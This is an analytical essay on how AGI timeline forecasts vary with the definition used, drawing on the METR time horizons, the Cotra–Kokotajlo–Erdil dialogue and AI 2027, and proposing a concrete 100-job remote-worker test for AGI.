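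The AI Impacts result is harder to defend. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation made up of those tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The surveyed researchers predicted it would come 69 years later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that they may have pictured a world where AI does everything better but people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood. Or they may not have thought carefully about the questions. The second explanation seems more likely, because the survey told them to ignore any advantage that comes from being human. In that case, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the forecast by decades, even though the two events are nearly the same.

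Forecasts of the same event show how much people disagree about progress. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast when 99% of fully remote jobs would be automated. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question, so the 36-year spread mostly reflects disagreement about how AI would develop.

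Kokotajlo and Cotra used much the same method, estimating how much computing power it would take to train a system that could do the work and when someone would have that much. Kokotajlo thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and only a little on long ones. Cotra thought models were still poor at learning from the material they were given and too easy to trick, and she expected many tedious problems in turning a capable model into a working product. She had been surprised that products took until 2023 to become as useful as she had expected them to be in 2021.

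Erdil thought there was a 50% chance that this method captured most of what mattered. He said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of it. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI, so he defaulted to the long timescales typical of technologies that nobody has a plan for. He also expected AI models to remain bad at applying what they had learned in one area to another. Most of the gap between 13 and 40 years therefore came from how much each trusted the method.

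### How the three have changed their minds

Cotra later moved a long way toward Kokotajlo's view. In later comments on *AI Timelines*, she wrote that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at programming-style tasks lasting a few hours, and that her forecast was now close to Ryan Greenblatt's. Greenblatt had put his at the geometric mean of her original forecast and Kokotajlo's, or about seven years. But she had also expected AI to book flights and shop for simple goods before it could do hour-long programming tasks. The programming came first, and she still found the assistants useless. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she argues that AI able to sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, which is a different and more physical milestone.

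Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was still 2027 when he looked back on the dialogue, but he moved it later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows. Unevenness was one reason that forecasts generally moved later. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI performance was, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Forecasts then moved earlier again, mainly because of fast progress in programming.

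Erdil has shortened his forecast less. A question to him in the same comments implies a median of about 2055 for remote jobs. In what seems to be his reply, he said that AI had exceeded his expectations at reasoning, but that its progress at staying coherent over long pieces of work was about what he had expected, so he saw no reason to cut his timeline by half or more. He made the full case for long timelines in an April 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He doubted that automated research alone could cause runaway progress, because experiments also need computing power. He also expected AI to take longer to acquire abilities that people find easy than abilities that impress them.

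Erdil and Kokotajlo also found an event on which their forecasts differed sharply. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for AI experiments. He thought that within four years AI would probably replace the engineers he would need to carry out most of them, while Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. Kokotajlo's forecast seems closer so far, since OpenAI's agents now do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person days, though often with help. This is only weak evidence about event planning or claims work, where Erdil's doubts about long-term coherence matter more.

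### When the last tasks take longest

The more uneven AI is, the more a forecast depends on the exact bar. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the years in which AI becomes able to do each remote task follow a normal distribution with a median of 2029. If σ is the standard deviation in years, AI reaches a share p of the tasks in the year

t = 2029 + σ × z(p)

where z(p) is 1.28 for 90% of tasks and 2.33 for 99%. A small σ means that AI masters most tasks at about the same time. A large one means that some come years before others.

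| Share of remote tasks AI can do | σ = 1 year | σ = 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2024 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2029 |
| 90% | 2030 | 2034 |
| 99% | 2031 | 2038 |

Two people who agree on the larger spread can therefore give dates nine years apart, because one defines AGI as doing half of remote tasks and the other as doing 99%. With the smaller spread, they would differ by only about two years. Requiring AI to do whole jobs makes the date later still. If each job has 20 necessary tasks and the tasks AI can't do are spread randomly across jobs, AI must be able to do about 99.5% of tasks to fill 90% of jobs. It reaches that level in 2032 with the smaller spread and 2039 with the larger one.

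In late 2026, AI could do only about 1% of remote tasks if the spread, σ, were 1, and nearly 30% if it were 4. AI can surely do more than 1% of office tasks to a professional standard, so the larger spread looks more realistic, at least with this median. With a larger spread, AI can do useful work sooner but takes longer to become capable of the last tasks.

The weakest assumption is that the curve is symmetrical, so that the hardest tasks lag the median by as much as the easiest ones led it. The hardest tasks might take far longer, as Erdil would expect, or less time if AI speeds up the research needed to master them. If automated research made progress five times faster from the start of 2030, then with σ = 4, AI would reach 90% of tasks late in 2030 and 99% about ten months later, instead of four years later.

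This explains why people who expect very fast progress often seem relaxed about definitions. Kokotajlo guessed that the automation of 99% of remote tasks, AI's ability to overpower humanity, and the ability to automate nearly all tasks, including physical ones, would all arrive in the same year and possibly the same month. For him, the choice among them hardly affects the date. Alexander is less certain how long it will take to get from AGI, as he defines it, to AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that it takes less than a year and a 25% chance that it takes more than ten. Someone with those odds should care very much which event a forecast refers to.

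### Extrapolating from software

Many of the earliest dates rest on METR's time horizons for software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) later corrected recent values downward by up to 20%.

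In May METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). The model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute had started its survey three weeks earlier, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Its experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and they underestimated how soon AI would get close to that figure.

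Extrapolating this trend makes the choice of bar look unimportant. Kokotajlo once thought that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Take a working year as 2,000 hours and start from three hours in May 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches one year in mid-2029 and three years around the end of 2029, so tripling the bar adds only about six months. The doubling time matters far more. The one-year horizon arrives in the summer of 2028 if doubling takes 89 days, and in 2031 if it takes 196. (Kokotajlo's own date was earlier than the four-month calculation gives, because he expected the doublings to speed up.)

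The calculation assumes that AI will gain whatever abilities it lacks today as its horizon lengthens. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other methods, one of which extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

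Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. But his rough lower bound for the current speed-up was only 1.04 times, from a METR study that METR thinks gave too low a figure. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, although people often overrate how much a tool helps them.

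All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but the group acknowledged that it might have chosen its estimates to fit what it already believed. Two of the methods measure programming and the third measures AI companies' sales, so even perfect agreement among them wouldn't show when AI could do other remote work, such as running a claims department. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, had a long tail in his forecast even for the coder, with a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

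In METR's tasks, a computer can usually check the answers, the instructions are complete, and no one is bargaining against the AI. Developers can train a model most easily under these conditions, as Toner and Karpathy argue, so METR's trend probably follows the part of remote work where AI is improving fastest. In the Remote Labor Index, longer freelance projects weren't harder for AI than shorter ones. Cotra's experience with shopping agents also suggests that a system can get through hours of programming while still failing at errands.

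The trend may also overstate progress in real software work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, even forecasts limited to programming should predict slower progress than the trend implies.

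That month, however, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. This prompted Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's investigators had unusual access to the company, but the published report omits some of the findings behind their conclusions, including the analysis of what might hold progress back.

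Naam and METR could both be right, because a company can improve its models faster while those models still need help with long, messy tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks people had good reason to move their forecasts earlier well before the report, but he still puts the chance of the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. He also warns that people's timelines refer to different milestones. In this case, the milestone is automated research inside AI companies. Remote work would be automated around the same time only if automated researchers quickly developed the abilities that other jobs need, as Aschenbrenner earlier assumed.

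### When a forecast comes due

*Situational Awareness* (Edison, 2026), a scorecard named after Aschenbrenner's essay, graded eight of his predictions in June 2026, two years after he published them. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. Edison runs a website that keeps the scores up to date and used Claude for much of the research and drafting, so the grades are best treated as one person's opinion. They are useful mainly because Edison also wrote down what would change each grade.

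The most clearly wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. Edison estimated that the best of them were only three to six months behind the leading commercial models, although a reader replied that the gap was much wider.

The prediction closest to the remote-worker definition was that AI would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. Edison marked it on track, citing GPT-5.4's score of about 83% on GDPval. But Edison would change the grade to wrong if, at the end of 2026, the best models still couldn't meet the scorecard's "drop-in coworker" bar, which is completing most entry-level office tasks without someone fixing the work afterwards. The prediction's grade could therefore depend on which standard is used, even for the same models in the same year. At Epoch AI, a manager would have sent back or rejected every piece of work the newest systems produced, though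 not all of it was entry-level.

Daniel Reeves had the same difficulty in 2025. He thought Aschenbrenner's prediction was absolutely right about homework and exams, but that Aschenbrenner had meant it to cover more. AGI Friday also quotes a later passage of the essay, in which drop-in remote workers "will start to widely automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs" by 2027 or 2028. A defender of this forecast could point to "start" and to software engineering, where AI already writes a great deal of code, while a critic could point to "widely" and "other cognitive jobs".

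Edison left the main prediction, AGI by 2027, open until January 1, 2028. It will fail if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by then, and Edison asked readers to help decide what "meaningful" should mean. Aschenbrenner described a system able to do all of an AI researcher's work, which is a much higher standard. OpenAI's research intern might already meet Edison's standard, but it doesn't meet Aschenbrenner's, because people still set the priorities and intervene to keep many of the tasks from failing.

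The *AI 2027* scenario gives a more specific date, July 2027, in a chapter titled "The Cheap Remote Worker". In it, a fictional company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller, cheaper version of its best model that is still better than the company's typical employee. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

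The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began, but Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was later, at 2030, as he told AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July the two had raised this to 75%. Counting from the scenario's start in spring 2025, the cheap remote worker would arrive in autumn 2028 at the slower pace, or spring 2028 at the faster. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

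Suppose a company releases a cheap agent in July 2027. It writes most software without help, and experts prefer its reports to those written by professionals. It also completes 60% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, but it needs someone to check its invoices and can't manage a difficult supplier. People who expected AGI in 2027 would say that the cheap remote worker had arrived on time, and could name thousands of companies that had stopped hiring programmers. Their critics would reply that the same companies still employed accountants, buyers and claims analysts, and both descriptions would be true. The agent would clearly fail the definition Kokotajlo accepted in 2023, which set the threshold at 99% of fully remote jobs. It would almost certainly fail Alexander's 90% threshold too, but people could argue for years about whether it met the "most" in OpenAI's charter.

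## Which other tests could replace the remote-worker test?

People could argue for years about whether an agent that writes most software but can't manage a supplier is AGI. A better test would settle the question sooner. Outsiders should be able to check its result without relying on the AI company's word. The result should still be meaningful when a system is very good at some tasks and very bad at others, and it should bear on effects people care about, such as whether they will keep their jobs.

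### A surprise job for a few days

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that keeps the idea of a remote worker but changes how it is tested. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional. The candidate gets a computer with a browser, an internet connection and Zoom, but no webcam. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

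The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance. Developers tend to tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and a hidden job makes this much harder. The training and feedback also show whether a system gets better when a manager corrects it, which the Remote Labor Index and GDPval don't measure. The AI doesn't have to pass for human. Ng recalls that in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the original Turing test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. A call-centre AI could admit to being an AI and still pass, which answers the objection that made Daniel Reeves drop the Turing test from his Manifold question.

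However, a few days in one job is a very small sample of what an uneven system can do. If judges draw remote jobs at random and the AI passes every trial, they need 5 trials to conclude with 95% confidence that it can do more than half of all remote jobs, 29 to conclude that it can do more than 90%, and 299 to conclude that it can do more than 99%. If each trial takes one human professional five days, 299 trials would take about six working years in total, which a large AI company could easily pay for. The jobs would have to be random, because a judge who could choose might make the test harder by picking a job full of difficult suppliers, or easier by picking programming.

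Each trial also needs to compare the AI with several skilled humans, because an AI that is exactly as good as one person will do worse than that person about half the time by chance. A trial of a few days can't show whether an AI working as a claims analyst will remember in March what went wrong in January. With enough random jobs and independent judges, outsiders could easily tell whether a system passed Ng's test, but the test would still mostly measure how well a system does in its first week.

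### Levels, floors and profiles

Reeves eventually turned to Levels of AGI, a framework with several grades that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed in *Position* (2023). It separates performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
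|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

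The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so the framework compares a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system doesn't need a body, but it must be able to learn new skills and request help when necessary. A system qualifies by showing that it can do the tasks, even if no one deploys it.

The levels help people see when they are using different standards for AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso, while Sam Altman's definition, a median co-worker, would be roughly Competent, so two definitions from the same company are two levels apart.

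Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count in their framework or what share of them a system must do. They think the required share will be very high but probably below 100%, and they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. An uneven system's grade depends on that share. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on 40% of tasks, the 90th on another 20% and the 50th on another 25%, and is no better than an unskilled person on the last 15%. It is an Expert if a level requires more than half of the tasks, Competent if it requires 80%, and only Emerging if it requires 90%.

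In 2026, Morris and colleagues suggested treating each level as a capability floor, with spikes of higher ability above it. The floor is the level a system reaches on its weakest abilities. They would report the system's profile alongside the floor, using measures such as their jaggedness index. The system in the example has an Emerging floor and Virtuoso spikes, and an employer could check its profile to see whether the weak 15% includes anything the job needs.

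This is the best of these proposals for describing an uneven system. The floor alone is unreliable because it is a minimum. Adding an ability to the list can lower it but never raise it, so two laboratories with different lists could report very different floors for the same model. Random error in the scores also lowers it. If a system is equally good at ten abilities, the lowest of its ten scores will on average be about one and a half standard errors below the true level.

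The link between the floor and economic effects is also uncertain. Morris and colleagues think AI with a Competent floor and the right spikes might replace workers in some sectors before it reaches Expert AGI. But some contractors have already lost work to systems with a lower floor, because their jobs didn't need the abilities those systems were weak in.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, describes how testers could measure a floor. It lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. A system above the sample's median in all ten faculties would have a floor at the 50th percentile.

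Outsiders could settle that once the tests exist. But existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) have large gaps, and a claims analyst needs all four. The comparison group also sets a lower standard than an employer would, since the median adult with a secondary education has never handled a claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing a system on the actual work before deploying it, and notes that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real tasks.

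### Doing without a single threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would stop looking for a better threshold. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed the world at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise, and they expect it to have no immediate effect because companies will take decades to adapt to it.

They also argue that each kind of definition fails. Benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that do well on benchmarks. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to check. Definitions based on economic effects depend on the world as much as on the system. For example, however capable an AI is, it can't outperform a medical researcher if people won't let it run large experiments on patients.

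That last objection matters less for a claims desk, because an insurer can test an AI system there for three months with the same permissions as an employee. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can reproduce every workplace in a laboratory, so a claim about most remote jobs would need trials with many employers.

Forecasters can also predict a specific event instead of "AGI". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, tries to avoid the term, though one trader on Manifold credits her, not Aschenbrenner, with first describing the drop-in remote worker. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She proposes a series of milestones for any sector, based on what would happen if the people or the machines disappeared.

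The software company from the discussion of automated coders illustrates these milestones. Its engineers can produce 100 units a month without AI and 200 with it. Which milestones the AI has reached depends on how much it could produce alone.

| Milestone | What it means | Output AI needs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI makes at least some progress without people | More than 0 |
| Parity | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | More than 100 |
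| Cotra's "full automation" | Losing the people would cut progress by less than 25% | More than 150 |
| Supremacy | Progress would speed up without people | More than 200 |

An AI that could produce 110 units alone would be past parity, which is essentially the automated-coder milestone, but still well short of Cotra's "full automation". Forecasters who give different dates for "automated AI research" may simply be referring to different rows of this table.

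These milestones handle unevenness well because they concern a whole sector's output, so an AI can make up for a weakness with a strength. But they are much harder for outsiders to check. Cotra thinks AI research might already have reached adequacy, but no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. To test for parity, a company would have to fire its staff. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) suggests tracking the automation of AI research task by task, which would at least give outsiders something to count.

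A specific milestone can reveal a disagreement about the future that the word "AGI" would hide. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks when AI systems and their robots could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee told Asterisk that it might never happen. But reaching this milestone would require AI systems and robots to run mines, factories and power plants, so it is a poor guide to when an insurer will stop hiring.

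### Shares of work and disruption

Another option is to measure each year how much work AI can do, without declaring any particular amount to be AGI. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is a question about the highest automation rate that the index's makers will report by the end of 2026. Anyone can look up the answer, and a system that does 40% of the projects gets credit for 40%. But if the makers publish a new version of the index, the question switches to it, so harder projects could lower the score even while AI was improving.

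Completing a share of test projects is also different from doing the same share of the economy's work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. Forecasters interested in jobs can ask about jobs directly. The *Labor Automation Tournament* on Metaculus has 93 questions, including how many software developers the US will employ in 2030 and what share of national income will go to workers. The questions about occupations are resolved using official statistics, with each occupation defined by a fixed 2018 classification.

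In October 2026, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* had a median forecast of 1% growth in US employment by 2027, followed by a decline of 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. The same site's median for the first "general" AI system was November 2030. Even if both forecasts are right, the arrival of AGI by that definition would be followed by only a modest fall in employment over five years. (The comparison is loose, because the forecasters differ and the typical question on the hub has only 27 active forecasters.)

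Under the O-ring model, though, employment can hold steady while AI takes over most of the tasks in each job, so employment figures can't replace a test of AI. A better measure would be the share of the hours people worked remotely in 2025 that AI could now cover, but no official survey measures that.

Toner prefers to ask "how crazy are things going to get, how soon?" without mentioning AGI. People can choose their own measure of "crazy", and she finds that this question leads to better conversations than asking when AGI will arrive. She asks sceptics what would happen if AI just kept getting better. This approach fits her view that the order in which abilities arrive matters as much as the end point, because the order affects who gains and loses power along the way.

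Her question is the most directly about effects, and it works however uneven the AI's abilities are. But "crazy" is too vague to settle a bet. If two people agree to measure it by, say, unemployment above 10%, they have written another milestone question, and they will have to decide whether AI or something else caused the unemployment. That question would still be about something that matters to people who have never heard of AGI.

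### Keeping the test and filling in the details

The remote-worker test still has the advantage that people understand it without learning a list of faculties or percentiles, and it concerns paid work rather than exams. Unlike the alternatives, it also marks the point at which employers no longer need people for most remote jobs. A company might reach parity in AI research long before that point, and a cognitive profile can't show when employers have reached it.

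Most of the test's problems come from leaving its terms open, and a forecaster can fix many of them in writing. The wording needs care in both directions. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* excludes jobs that legally require a person but otherwise demands every one, so a single surviving job anywhere would settle it as "no". A more useful question might read:

> By December 31, 2030, will one AI system match experienced workers in at least 90 of 100 remote jobs as those jobs existed in 2025?

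1. **Jobs.** An independent organiser draws the 100 jobs at random from those that Americans did in 2025 entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. A job's chance of selection is proportional to the number of people who did it. The organiser preserves the 2025 job descriptions, files and software, and keeps the list secret from AI developers.
2. **System.** The same model and harness must do every job, and the developer can't adapt it to any of them. It doesn't have to be on sale.
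3. **Adjustment.** The system gets the accounts, documents, training and manager's time that a new employee would get. Nobody rebuilds the work around it.
4. **Trial.** The system works for 60 working days, and three people with at least a year's experience do the same work in parallel. Independent assessors rate the final 20 days. The system passes if it does at least as well as the middle person of the three and makes no mistake for which an employer would dismiss someone.
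5. **Cost.** Computing, repeated attempts and human checking together cost no more than the job's median pay and benefits in 2025, adjusted for inflation.
6. **Result.** The answer is "yes" if a system passes 90 trials by the deadline and "no" if the trials take place and none does. If nobody runs the trials, the question is void. The organiser publishes the result for every job.

The 90% comes from Scott Alexander's definition, and a forecaster who prefers "most" or 99% can change that one number. The trials would need 18,000 days of human work, or 72 working years. At an assumed $75,000 a year, that work would cost $5.4 million, plus the cost of assessors and people to play colleagues and customers.

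Publishing every result also makes the threshold less important. If the system passed 84 trials, the answer would be "no", but everyone could see which 16 jobs it failed and whether they had anything in common. Repeating the trials each year would show how the share of passes was growing.

With a sample of only 100, luck could affect the result. A system that could do 87% of remote jobs would have nearly a one-in-four chance of passing at least 90 trials. Sixty days is also far shorter than a career, and a trial in 2030 would have to partly reconstruct the 2025 claims desk. The rule that voids the question could also make forecasts overstate AI's abilities. A developer is more likely to cooperate with the trials if it expects to pass, so a forecast of 60% would mean a 60% chance of success *if* the trials happen, and the chance that AI can do the jobs by 2030 could be a good deal lower.
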